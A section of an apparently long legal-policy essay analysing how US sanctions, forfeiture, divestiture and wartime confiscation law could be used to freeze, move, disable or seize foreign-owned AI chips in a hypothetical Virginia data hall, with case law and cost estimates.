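### What the tariff ruling means for a chip freeze

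On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* by six votes to three. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and had used IEEPA to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. Trump's lawyers relied on the power IEEPA gives the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

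Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. A tariff is a tax, the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government couldn't point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Reading IEEPA to allow tariffs would also make part of it unconstitutional, because "regulate" applies to exports too, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

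IEEPA lets the President investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit dealings in foreign property. For freezing property, the most important part of Roberts's opinion is his reading of the verbs other than "regulate". He wrote that they would be "wasted ink" if "regulate" meant everything the government claimed. He read each verb as authorising a distinct step in sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them, and gave a 2001 ban on diamonds from Sierra Leone's rebels as an example. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 permitted actions by combining the nine verbs with eleven kinds of dealing, and wrote that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue.

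Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, joined only by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, partly because the tariffs were so large and so new. The government had predicted that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's half century. The three refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, since emergencies can give a President a pretext for taking over Congress's powers. May's supplement attributes the result to this doctrine, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) points out that those passages are not binding. Kagan, with Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

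The majority expressly declined to set the "metes and bounds" of the power to regulate imports, so the ruling did not define what IEEPA allows short of taxation. It also left the emergency declarations in place. A month later Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency (Federal Register, 2026), although he could no longer use it to impose tariffs under IEEPA.

On a narrow reading, *Learning Resources* helps a President who wants to freeze chips. Tariffs failed because they were unlike the actions IEEPA authorizes, whereas prohibiting the use of foreign property is one of the 99 such actions Kagan counted. Jackson went further and concluded from the committee reports that Congress wrote IEEPA so that Presidents could freeze and control foreign property. The votes also look favourable. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and would not extend the major questions doctrine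 to a foreign-affairs statute. Kagan and the justices who joined her found the doctrine unnecessary. Roberts rejected a foreign-affairs exception to it largely because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose peacetime tariffs, and he left open how he would treat other powers.

The first objection to a sweeping freeze is its size. Freezing the Virginia hall's $375 million of chips would hardly raise a major question. But an order covering a tenth of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide would freeze about $63 billion of chips at the Virginia price. That is more than the nearly $50 billion at stake when the Court refused to read a public-health statute as allowing a national ban on evictions. An order on that scale would also have little precedent if it froze Japanese or Canadian owners' servers simply because they were AI servers. Kagan's group might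 also object, without relying on any special doctrine, if the President used small foreign shareholdings to regulate what is really a domestic industry.

A freeze limited to owners under the control of hostile governments would most likely survive a court challenge. A freeze that used "any interest" to control AI computing in general would probably lose, and I would expect the government to lose faster if it charged for exemptions. A licence fee per chip-hour would raise revenue, and all six Justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA does not allow that.

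### Communications, content and model weights

Section 1702(b) bars the President from regulating four kinds of activity, even "indirectly": personal communications that transfer nothing of value, humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and the import or export of "information or informational materials". Owners of AI chips would care about the communications and information exceptions. The information exception covers publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and similar material in any format.

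A GPU is clearly not informational material, but a machine may store or send a lot of it. The TikTok cases of 2020 tested how far the protection for such material extends to the companies and equipment behind it. That August, Trump used the supply-chain emergency to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Commerce Department then told app stores to stop distributing TikTok and, from November, American companies to stop hosting its data and carrying its traffic.

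The government argued that it was regulating only business deals between companies. Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, disagreed and suspended the app-store ban on 27 September, hours before it was due to begin. The ban's purpose was to stop Americans from sharing videos and messages on TikTok, so in his view it regulated information indirectly. The government also claimed that TikTok users' messages transferred something of value, because their presence on the app benefited ByteDance. Nichols replied that this reading would leave nothing of the exception for personal communications. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, suspended the wider ban, including its hosting rules, in a suit by three people who made TikTok videos. Nichols also blocked the hosting rules in December.

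These rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court decided the question because Biden withdrew the order in June 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a separate statute that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. IEEPA's exceptions limit only the powers granted by IEEPA, so they did not apply to the new statute.

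The hosting rules are the nearest precedent for a freeze on servers. If the Virginia hall ran a video platform or a news site for users abroad, and the order aimed to silence it, the owner would have a strong claim. The claim would be much weaker if OFAC froze everything a military supplier owned and some of it hosted a website. Otherwise any sanctioned company could protect its servers by hosting a blog on them. OFAC could also lower the risk by issuing a general licence that let customers copy their files before the servers were shut down.

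A data hall that only trains models gets little help from the exception, since no finished content is crossing a border. It is less clear whether the exception covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are a file, the statutory list is open-ended, and weights that anyone can download look a lot like a publication. But a model is arguably closer to a working tool than to a film or a book. OFAC's rules for Iran and several other programmes also protect only material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal, which would exclude a model that a foreign customer has paid someone to train. No court in the TikTok litigation had reason to consider weights.

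The uncertainty matters most if the government wants to stop a foreign owner from copying a dangerous model out of Virginia. The owner could argue that IEEPA doesn't let the government block this export of information, even if the freeze on the chips is valid. But the exception doesn't cover exports that the government already controls on national-security grounds. In January 2025 the Commerce Department imposed such controls on the closed weights of the largest models, and in May 2025 it announced that it would drop them. Officials planning to freeze the hall would want a similar control in place before serving the order.

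## What a blocking order does to installed chips, and whether it can move them

If OFAC designated the Virginia hall's foreign parent, the chips would still be in their racks the next day, and the Delaware company would still own them. OFAC describes blocked property as "frozen", not seized, but the owner needs a licence to exercise the rights that normally come with title.

Running a server is one of those rights, so OFAC would almost certainly treat the freeze as a ban on using the chips, though its standard regulations are less explicit. The eCFR's *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which OFAC applies to human-rights abusers and corrupt officials, use the usual wording that nobody may transfer, pay, export, withdraw or otherwise deal in the property. They don't mention operating a machine that is already installed, so an owner could argue that a training run that began before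 the order involves no new dealing. An order for AI chips should explicitly forbid "use", as IEEPA allows, as well as remote logins and new computing jobs.

### Who would switch the machines off

The administrators may work abroad, beyond the reach of a US prosecutor, but their suppliers are in Virginia. The standard regulations forbid anyone to provide goods or services to a blocked person or for its benefit. That covers the landlord who supplies electricity to the hall, the network carrier, and the engineer who replaces failed power supplies. Even if the administrators ignore the order, they can't run anything once the landlord cuts the power. The order can therefore do much to stop use of the chips as well as forbid it, at least where an American company runs the building. It would work less well if the foreign group owned the building and its generators.

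In guidance on its Russia sanctions, OFAC (2018) says that nobody may keep working for a blocked company, or stay on its board, without authorisation. Some steps in leaving may also need a licence. Read literally, this guidance means that a technician at the Delaware company would need permission to shut down 1,500 servers properly.

OFAC usually deals with such problems by issuing general licences alongside the designation. When it sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and his companies in April 2018, it gave customers of the largest of those companies about two months to wind down their dealings. That would be too long if the worry is a dangerous training run, because the Virginia hall could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a day. A 48-hour licence that covered only copying customers' files and shutting down would work better.

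A minority stake leads to a much weaker freeze. If a blocked person holds 30 percent of a company with a GPU cluster, OFAC's guidance suggests the company may be able to keep operating, and keep its chips running, as long as it pays that person's dividends into a blocked account.

### Reports, inspections and penalties

Part 501 of OFAC's rules, as republished on CustomsMobile, requires anyone in the United States who holds blocked property to report it through OFAC's online system within 10 business days. The holder must also file a report by 30 September each year on all blocked property held on 30 June. The report describes the property, gives its location and estimated value, names the sanctioned party and attaches the paperwork. The holder must keep records for as long as the property is blocked and for ten years afterwards.

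These forms don't cover whether a machine is running, the fact an official would most want to know about the Virginia hall. OFAC can ask for more by requiring a sworn report or subpoenaing electronic records, including metadata. For a data hall, it would want electricity readings and network logs.

The easiest way to check that blocked chips are off is to measure the hall's electricity use. At full load, 12,000 H100s draw 8.4 megawatts, while a hall that is off should draw only enough for lights, alarms and cameras. Even sixteen H100s, the smallest cluster MIRI's draft covers, would draw about 11 kilowatts, which would be noticeable if the rest of the hall were off. But if OFAC had licensed most of the hall to go on serving American customers, 11 kilowatts would not be noticeable, because it is about 0.13 percent of the full load. Enforcing a partial licence would therefore require resident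 inspectors or software that records every job.

OFAC relies on reports, subpoenas and informants, and doesn't normally post inspectors next to blocked property. The Treasury can pay whistleblowers whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million. OFAC also relies on the threat of large penalties to deter violations. The maximum civil penalty for each violation of IEEPA is a fixed sum that rises with inflation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, so selling the Virginia chips in breach of a freeze could cost the seller $750 million.

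Smaller dealings can also bring large fines. Gracetown, a New York property manager, looked after three luxury homes that Deripaska had bought. OFAC told it by certified mail that he was sanctioned, but over the next two years it accepted 24 payments due to another of his companies, $31,250 in all. OFAC fined it $7.1 million, about 228 times as much (OFAC 2025). Failing to report blocked property carries a much smaller penalty than dealing in it. Gracetown also failed to report the blocked debt for more than 45 months, which accounted for only $71,094 of the maximum penalty. Ignoring a subpoena costs more. Almost $2 million of a $215 million fine on the investment firm GVA Capital was for its long failure to produce records (Morgan Lewis 2025: *OFAC Action Shows Risk of Not Recognizing That ‘Property Interests’ Include ‘Any Interest Whatsoever’*).

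These penalties would worry the Virginia landlord more than the foreign parent, which may have nothing else in the United States to lose.

### Who pays to keep the chips

Under the standard regulations, the owner or operator must pay to maintain blocked physical property and can't use blocked funds to do it. The freeze also covers the owner's American bank accounts, so the money has to come from abroad, and accepting it requires a licence. OFAC has issued a standing licence for this in its narcotics programme. According to CustomsMobile, a sanctioned trafficker can send unblocked money from outside the United States to maintain his property, and anyone who handles the payments must report them.

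Idle servers use little power but take up expensive space. Wholesale data-centre capacity cost around $180 per kilowatt a month in 2024, so 8.4 megawatts would cost about $18 million a year, even with the machines off. Insurance would be extra, and the insurer would need a licence too. The foreign parent might well stop paying. The landlord would then have 1,500 servers that it couldn't sell, throw out or keep in place of rent, because the rules void any unlicensed lien or court judgment against blocked property.

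A landlord could still be penalised after getting a licence. In 2012 OFAC penalised the Richland Trace Homeowners Association, which had a licence to sell a blocked condominium, because it had also reimbursed itself for the owner's arrears.

OFAC has treated ships and aircraft in much the same way. Bill Clinton's April 1993 order against Yugoslavia let the government sell detained ships and aircraft and charged their owners for upkeep. In March 2022 OFAC identified a yacht and an Airbus jet belonging to the Russian businessman Viktor Vekselberg as blocked, and warned that maintenance, crew and docking or landing fees could count as forbidden dealings. A yacht soon becomes unusable without maintenance, but servers in a dry room last much longer, so cutting off maintenance would do less to keep them out of use. Goods in transit are simpler, since a freight company holding a blocked owner's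 crate of GPUs must keep it rather than return it.

### How much value a freeze destroys

OFAC's rules require a frozen bank account to earn interest, but a frozen GPU cluster loses value every month. The table starts from the Virginia hall's $375 million price and estimates its value in two ways. The first spreads the cost evenly over six years, which is at the long end of the useful lives large companies assume for servers. The second assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate, and that old chips fall in price to match.

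| Length of freeze | Value, written off over six years | Value, if prices track better chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $313 million | $288 million |
| 3 years | $188 million | $171 million |
| 6 years | $0 | $78 million |
| 9 years | $0 | $35 million |

The last row is close to the average length that Casey and colleagues measured for IEEPA emergencies. After that long, the owner would recover machines worth between nothing and a tenth of their price. The owner would also lose the rent. At $2 per chip-hour, a common price for an H100 in 2025, the hall would bring in $210 million a year if every chip were always rented. Even at half that revenue, four years of lost rent would exceed the cost of the chips, although the owner would save on electricity.

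An emergency can outlast any particular freeze, because OFAC often takes people off its lists while the emergency continues. But long freezes on individual property are not rare. Consarc's furnaces had been frozen for about five years when the D.C. Circuit ruled on them in 1995, and a GPU cluster would lose most of its value in that time. The government tends to describe freezes as temporary, partly because this helps it argue that it owes the owner no compensation. That description is fair for a bank deposit or a plot of land, but for AI chips it is accurate only for a year or so, after which the owner is permanently losing most of what was frozen.

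A freeze can reduce the chips' resale value without reducing the risk they pose. If algorithms go on improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, after a three-year freeze the same 12,000 chips could train a model that would have needed 324,000 H100s at the start, even though their resale price would have halved. A government that wants to keep the capability out of use can't just wait for the hardware to become obsolete.

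OFAC can spare the owner some of the loss by selling the property. The regulations let it liquidate blocked goods and put the net proceeds in an interest-bearing account in the owner's name, or issue a licence directing the holder to sell. At 4 percent, $375 million would earn $15 million a year. But an ordinary buyer would turn the chips back on, so OFAC would have to find a buyer willing to keep them off or run them under inspection, and that buyer would pay less.

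The US government could even be the buyer. It would get title to the chips without meeting the wartime conditions for confiscation, while the owner's payment sat in a blocked account. The owner would argue that this amounts to vesting, and would have a good point, because the cash would be as inaccessible as the chips were.

### Whether "direct and compel" covers relocation

The government may be able to move the chips without compelling anyone. The landlord wants his hall back but needs a licence to send the servers to a cheaper warehouse. OFAC could grant the licence on condition that the warehouse is a monitored site. The move is manageable, because an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so all 1,500 servers weigh just under 200 tonnes, or around ten heavy truckloads. If the servers will stay off, the new site needs no more electricity than any other warehouse.

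If the owner and the landlord both refuse to move the chips, the government must rely on IEEPA's power to "direct and compel". The statute applies those verbs to dealings that include holding, transfer and transportation, so on its face it covers an order to move servers. The main authority on how much a President can compel is *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 1981, eight days after hearing argument.

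In November 1979 Iranians took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran, and Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, sued Iran for $3.4 million over its study of a site for a nuclear power plant, and a court let it attach Iranian bank assets to secure the claim. In January 1981 Carter made a deal to free the hostages, cancelled the attachments and ordered banks to transfer the frozen assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The deal sent most of the money to Iran or its creditors and set aside up to $1 billion to pay awards from a new claims tribunal. Dames & Moore argued that IEEPA allowed a President only to continue a freeze or end it.

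Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, rejected this because it would have made the words "transfer", "compel" and "nullify" meaningless. He held that IEEPA authorised both cancelling the attachments and compelling the transfer.

An order to relocate the Virginia servers would in some ways demand less, because the chips would stay in the country and the Delaware company would still own them. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts also read each of IEEPA's verbs as authorising a different step, which suggests that "compel" adds something to "prohibit". Presidents have used the power to gather frozen property in one place. In February 2022 Joe Biden blocked about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank and required American financial institutions to move it into a single account at the New York Fed.

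The counterargument is that nobody in these cases forced an unwilling owner to give up control of a physical object. Iran had agreed to the 1981 transfer. A creditor objected, but its attachment depended on a Treasury licence that the government could revoke at any time. The Afghan order comes closer, since the central bank hadn't consented. But the United States didn't recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which left unclear who could object on the bank's behalf.

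The outcome might depend on who controls access to the new site. If a contractor chosen by the owner ran it and inspectors only watched, the order would look like regulation of where someone holds and transports property. If federal guards controlled access, it would look much more like a seizure, and the Delaware company could cite the KindHearts ruling that a freeze alone was a seizure.

Rehnquist also tried to limit what later courts could take from the case. He said the Court was not laying down general guidelines for other situations, and he stressed "the narrowness of our decision". But his closing words were mainly about Carter's and Reagan's suspension of Americans' claims against Iran. IEEPA did not authorise that suspension, and the Court allowed it because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The ruling on transfers rests on the words of the statute, so it is stronger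 than the closing paragraphs suggest. A judge could confine it to settlements with foreign governments, but would then have to explain what else the word "compel" does in the statute.

On balance, a President could probably order the chips of a hostile foreign owner into a monitored site.

### Why the same words probably don't allow destruction

IEEPA doesn't list destroying property among the things a President can order. The best argument for such a power is that he can "nullify" any right in foreign-linked property, as Carter did in 1981 when his order permanently cancelled Dames & Moore's attachment. But the government had warned from the start that it could revoke that attachment, and the Delaware company's title to its chips has no such condition.

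IEEPA's wartime conditions on confiscation also count against a power to destroy frozen chips. If a President could destroy them under the ordinary freezing power, those conditions would stop the government from keeping an owner's property but not from ruining it, which would be a strange thing for Congress to have intended.

The same objection applies to a firmware change that permanently disables a processor. Reversible measures are much easier to defend, since they only enforce a ban on use. Inspectors could remove the optical links that join the servers, but each server could still run a model on its own eight chips. Removing the power supplies and storing them elsewhere would be more effective. Reversible measures get harder to defend as time passes. An owner who got the chips back after nine years in a warehouse would have little more than if they had been shredded at the start, and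 a court could well take that loss into account.

### People with terrorism judgments against the owner

A freeze keeps ordinary creditors away from the chips, but the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 lets people who have won damages over an act of terrorism collect from the blocked assets of the "terrorist party" responsible. That party can be a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, or one of its agencies. President Clinton had waived an earlier law with a similar aim, so Congress wrote the 2002 act to apply despite any other provision of law.

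OFAC and the families of victims have since fought over who gets frozen money. A front company for Iran's Revolutionary Guard tried to wire almost $10 million through Wells Fargo in New York, and OFAC froze it. The Justice Department sued to forfeit the money, and OFAC gave it a licence to do so. Two groups with judgments against Iran wanted the same money. The government argued that its licence had unfrozen the money, so the act no longer applied to it.

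Judge Katsas (2025), in *Estate of Jeremy Isadore Levin v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A*, ruled for the families more than five years after the money was frozen. The licence let the bank hand the money to the government only if a court ordered forfeiture, and until then the money had to stay in an account. He reasoned that if any licence were enough to defeat such a claim, the executive could get around the act by licensing itself. The Fifth and Seventh Circuits had earlier sided with the government on similar facts, so it is uncertain what a federal court in Virginia would do.

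This law would not affect a Chinese technology group with no terrorism judgment against it. But if the Revolutionary Guard owned the Virginia hall through a chain of shell companies, victims of terrorism with unpaid judgments could go after the chips. The victims of the 1998 embassy bombings alone hold judgments worth almost $1 billion, more than twice the price of the chips. They would want cash, so a court would have the chips sold, and the buyer would presumably turn them on.

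The government could file for forfeiture before the families try to attach the chips, but that would help only partly. Two courts can't control the same property at once, so a forfeiture suit in Virginia would keep a court in Washington from attaching the chips. But Katsas held that this rule doesn't stop a second claim in the same court, so the families could file in the Virginia court.

### Forfeiting chips after a crime

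Federal prosecutors already seize AI chips from smugglers. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (December 2025) reports the seizure of more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, roughly 5,000 chips at the Virginia price. Prosecutors alleged that workers for another man in the wider scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, SANDKYAN, and that shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. In a larger case, agents arrested the owner of another technology company in October over servers bound for China, according to the department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

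Seizing property gives the government only possession. To win a forfeiture order, prosecutors have to connect the goods to a crime. The export-control statute makes this fairly easy for goods that someone tried to ship illegally. The Justice Department's *U.S. Files Forfeiture Action Against Two Anti-Submarine Warfare Crew Trainers* describes a case in which prosecutors used that statute, along with smuggling and money-laundering laws, to seek forfeiture of mobile classrooms on their way from South Africa to the Chinese military.

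None of this applies to the Virginia owner, who bought the chips legally and never tried to export them. Wilfully running them after a freeze would be a crime, but IEEPA has no forfeiture clause. The general forfeiture statute covers the proceeds of sanctions violations and property involved in laundering money for them, which doesn't obviously include chips that were only left running.

Vekselberg's yacht shows how payments can fill that gap. Spanish police seized it in April 2022 at the United States' request. American prosecutors alleged that his associates had sent dollars through US banks to pay for its upkeep while hiding that he owned it, and they sought the yacht as property involved in money laundering. A foreign parent that secretly wired money for the Virginia hall's running costs could face the same claim. If the government seized the hall, it would take over those costs. It spent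 at least $600,000 a month on the *Amadea*, a superyacht it seized in Fiji in 2022, during the forfeiture case.

Terrorism law gives prosecutors a wider power because it allows forfeiture of all the assets of a group engaged in terrorism, without tying each asset to a crime. The Trump administration appears to be relying on this power to seize oil tankers at sea because of their ties to the Revolutionary Guard, which Trump designated as a terrorist organisation in 2019. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, questioned the reach of this approach in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Hvylya's summary of his essay, the government would need a different legal theory for ships without such ties. He also warned that other countries may retaliate by seizing American cargo. The government would likewise need a different legal theory to seize a data hall belonging to a Chinese technology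 company.

### Forcing the owner to sell

A different statute, section 721 of the Defense Production Act, lets the President make a foreign owner give up an American business. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, and the President can prohibit a deal years after it closed. He must find that other laws don't give enough protection, but that finding need not cover IEEPA, so he doesn't have to try a freeze first.

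The order closest to the Virginia case came in May 2024. MineOne, a majority Chinese-owned company, had bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Biden gave it 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land, and he needed neither the "direct and compel" power nor a declared emergency to do so. But the concern was what the equipment could do from that site. MineOne kept title to its machines, and the order didn't require it to switch them off for good.

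In January 2026 Trump used the same law to unwind a purchase of chip-making assets. HieFo, a Delaware company owned by a Chinese national, had agreed to pay $2.92 million for a business that makes indium phosphide chips, which are used in optical communications. SiliconANGLE's *Trump blocks China-linked HieFo from acquiring US firm’s semiconductor assets* (2026) reported that Trump gave HieFo 180 days to divest. The small price shows that the government doesn't reserve this power for large deals.

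Enforcement can take a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the case of Suirui, a Chinese company that bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of display technology, in 2020. In July 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days, a deadline that CFIUS later extended. When Suirui still hadn't sold, the Justice Department filed its first lawsuit to enforce an order under this law. A judge appointed a receiver for Jupiter on 26 May 2026, 322 days after the order. On the six-year schedule, the Virginia chips would lose about $55 million in value in that time.

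A receiver or an American buyer would normally keep the machines running, so divestiture suits a government that objects to the owner more than to the computing. Divestiture requires a transaction that CFIUS can review. If the foreign group set up the Delaware company itself and bought its chips new, it never acquired an existing American business, and the government's case would depend on whether the hall's lease is one of the real estate leases that CFIUS can review.

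## Taking title during armed hostilities

The routes described so far make the government an owner only through a court or a sale. IEEPA's confiscation clause, which Congress added six weeks after the September 11 attacks, lets the President transfer property to the United States by order alone. But the clause applies only in a conflict, and only to owners who took part in it, so it usually covers hardly any of the foreign-owned AI hardware in the country.

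### What the clause requires

The confiscation clause is in the same subsection of the U.S. Code as the freezing power, so a President who wants to confiscate property still needs a declared emergency. The clause also applies only while the country "is engaged in armed hostilities", or after a foreign state or foreign nationals have attacked it. Because the hostilities condition is in the present tense, a President who relies on it has to act before the hostilities end. The statute sets no deadline for responding to a past attack.

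The President must then determine that the owner "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" those hostilities or attacks. Because of this requirement, which the freezing power lacks, the clause doesn't automatically cover an ordinary company from a hostile state. Suppose American and Chinese forces were exchanging fire in the Taiwan Strait, and a games studio from Shenzhen owned 500 GPU servers in Oregon. OFAC could freeze the servers because the studio is Chinese. To confiscate them, the President would have to find that the studio itself had helped the war effort. Paying taxes in China would be a poor basis for that finding, since it would exclude no Chinese company. The clause covers "any foreign person", so an Emirati firm that helped the Chinese navy would qualify even if its own government was neutral.

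Property of the hostile state itself is the easy case. Property of state-owned companies is harder, because the Supreme Court held in a 1983 case about a Cuban bank that courts should normally treat such companies as separate from the state, though it made an exception for that bank.

The clause also covers less property per owner than a freeze does, because a freeze covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", while confiscation covers only property "of" the hostile party. The Delaware company's lawyers would argue that the Virginia chips are not the parent's property, and the Dole Food ruling on parents and subsidiaries helps them much more here than against a freeze.

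| The hostile party's stake | What a freeze can cover | What the government could take |
|---|---|---|
| Owns servers in Virginia directly | The servers | The servers |
| Owns all of the Delaware company | The company's servers | The shares, and the servers only if a court disregards the company |
| Owns 8 percent of the company | Arguably the servers | The 8 percent |
| Has lent money against the servers | Arguably the servers | The loan and the lien |
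| Has paid a deposit on undelivered servers | The servers | The buyer's claim to delivery or a refund |

Taking the shares would probably be enough. Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, so the Treasury could take them even if the parent keeps its records abroad. As the new sole shareholder, the Treasury could replace the directors, and the new board could order the machines shut off. Taking over a loan would be much less useful, because the government would become the borrower's lender and could claim the chips only if the borrower defaulted.

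Location also matters more for confiscation than for a freeze. The government can freeze servers in the Frankfurt branch of an American cloud provider because a US person holds them, but the confiscation clause applies only to property subject to US jurisdiction. The government could argue that controlling the branch is enough, but on the plainer reading it could freeze the servers but not take them.

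Once the President confiscates property, title passes to whatever "agency or person" he picks, on terms he sets. He could give the Virginia chips to the Energy Department for its national laboratories or to a private contractor. The clause's list of what the new holder may do ends with "otherwise dealt with", which probably covers shredding the chips. The freezing power probably doesn't allow that. IEEPA also protects anyone who obeys an order in good faith, so the landlord could let the government remove the chips without worrying that the former owner would sue him.

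### Whether a cyberattack is an "attack"

The statute doesn't define "attacked", and no court appears to have decided whether hacking qualifies. During the debate over Russian money frozen in the United States, the Harvard constitutional scholar Tribe (2022) argued in *Does American Law Currently Authorize the President to Seize Sovereign Russian Assets?* that hacking can qualify. He noted that Joe Biden's sanctions order of April 2021 had already accused Russia of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" against the United States. Paul Stephan, an international lawyer at the University of Virginia, had objected that Russia had not attacked the United States under international law. Tribe replied that American law governs the question, that the President decides it, and that judges would be extremely unlikely to second-guess him.

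Tribe is probably right about how reluctant judges would be, but the statute's wording supports him less than he suggests. The phrase "that he determines" applies to the owner's part in the attack. Whether the United States "has been attacked" is a separate condition that the statute doesn't leave to the President. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to interpret "attacked" without deferring to the executive, but would probably still accept the executive's account of who did the hacking.

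The surrounding words also suggest that "attacked" refers to violence. It appears next to "armed hostilities", and the House Judiciary Committee's report on the 2001 amendments, which Casey and colleagues quote, describes the trigger as an "armed attack". Foreign hackers break into American networks constantly, and the cyber emergency has run since 2015, so if ordinary hacking were enough, the President could use the clause at any time and the wartime limit would have no effect. A hack that blacked out a city and killed hospital patients would be a much stronger case for using the clause than one that stole emails.

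### Whether renting out compute is "aiding"

For a foreign cloud company that rents GPUs to its country's army, the test is whether it aided "such hostilities or attacks against the United States", which is narrower than whether it helped the army. The company meets that test if the army used the chips to pick targets among American ships, but the case is weak if the army used them for payroll. Training a targeting model before the fighting began would probably count, since the clause also covers those who "planned" the hostilities and so includes preparations.

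Most cases would be less clear, because a cloud provider often doesn't know what its customers are computing, and the clause doesn't specify whether the owner must have known. An owner would cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided and abetted an Islamic State attack merely by offering the group the same service as everyone else. The government would answer that *Taamneh* was about paying damages to victims under another statute, and that in IEEPA Congress left the finding about each owner to the President. A court would probably uphold a finding based on an actual military contract, and might well reject one based on the owner's nationality plus a general suspicion. The government would lose little by waiting for better evidence, since OFAC could freeze the chips in the meantime.

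The clause covers only foreign-owned property. If an American company owned the Virginia chips and rented them to the hostile army, the President couldn't confiscate them under it, however much the chips had helped the army.

### Who decides that hostilities exist

Unlike TWEA, the clause doesn't require Congress to declare war, and it doesn't say who decides whether hostilities exist. The Supreme Court faced a similar question in the *Prize Cases* of 1863. Lincoln had blockaded Southern ports in April 1861, before Congress met, and the navy had captured ships that tried to trade with them. The owners argued that the captures were illegal without a declared war. The Court upheld the captures by five votes to four, and held that the President had the power to decide whether the resistance he faced amounted to war. A modern judge would be no more willing to rule that a visible exchange of missiles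 isn't hostilities.

The House committee's report describes a narrower power, which applies after an armed attack or where Congress has passed a law authorising force. On that reading, a President who went to war without authorisation from Congress couldn't confiscate anything unless the other side had attacked the United States. But the report was written for an earlier House bill, which would have held the proceeds in a separate account until a later statute released them. The enacted clause has no such account and doesn't mention authorising force, so a court that starts from the text would probably give the report little weight.

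A President might have political reasons not to use the clause. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires him to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves, and administrations have sometimes denied that their operations count as hostilities. Barack Obama's lawyers did so in 2011 during months of air strikes on Libya. A President who confiscates property under the clause has to take the position that the country is engaged in hostilities, in an order that his critics in Congress can cite against him.

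Who started the fighting may not matter either. But the owner must have taken part in hostilities "against the United States". If the United States bombed a foreign data centre to stop a training run and the other country didn't shoot back, American forces would be engaged in hostilities, but it would be hard to say that the other country was engaged in hostilities against the United States.

### Iraq in 2003

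George W. Bush used the clause on 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. In Executive Order 13290, which the U.S. Code reprints, he determined that the United States and Iraq were engaged in armed hostilities and that confiscating Iraqi state property was in the American interest. Congress had authorised the war five months earlier, so the question of who decides whether armed hostilities exist did not really arise.

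The order gave the Treasury title to all blocked funds in American accounts in the names of the Iraqi government, its central bank, its oil marketing organisation and two state banks. One of the banks, Rafidain, had pledged the money for Consarc's furnaces. The order also let the Treasury Secretary confiscate any other property of the Iraqi government, including companies it controlled, without going back to the President.

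Bush did not take title to diplomatic and consular funds, or to money that people with terrorism judgments against Iraq had already started to collect. Casey and colleagues put those judgments at about $300 million. The victims eventually received about $140 million from the vested assets to cover what was still unpaid.

Later claimants did worse. Weeks after the order, the families of two people killed on September 11 won a judgment against Iraq and tried to collect it from the vested money. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, turned them down because the money had belonged to the United States since March and was no longer a blocked asset. Confiscating the Virginia chips would therefore prevent victims with terrorism judgments against the owner from having them sold, which they could do if the chips were only frozen.

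The vested money totaled about $1.9 billion. By March 2004 the occupation authority in Baghdad had spent $1.67 billion of it on expenses such as civil servants' pay and pensions. In August 2003 Bush signed a second order, which covered the property of former Iraqi officials and their families.

The seizure of Iraqi assets is an incomplete precedent for AI chips. The March 2003 order took bank balances held in the names of state bodies, so nobody had to decide whether a subsidiary's property belonged to its parent or collect thousands of machines from an unwilling landlord. Iraq's money had been frozen since 1990 and had earned interest, so the long wait cost the Treasury nothing, whereas 13-year-old GPUs would be worth little.

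Ashcroft had wanted the power to take terrorist money, but according to Casey and colleagues the government has apparently never used it on al Qaeda's assets in the United States. It has sought forfeiture in court instead.

### Iran in 2026

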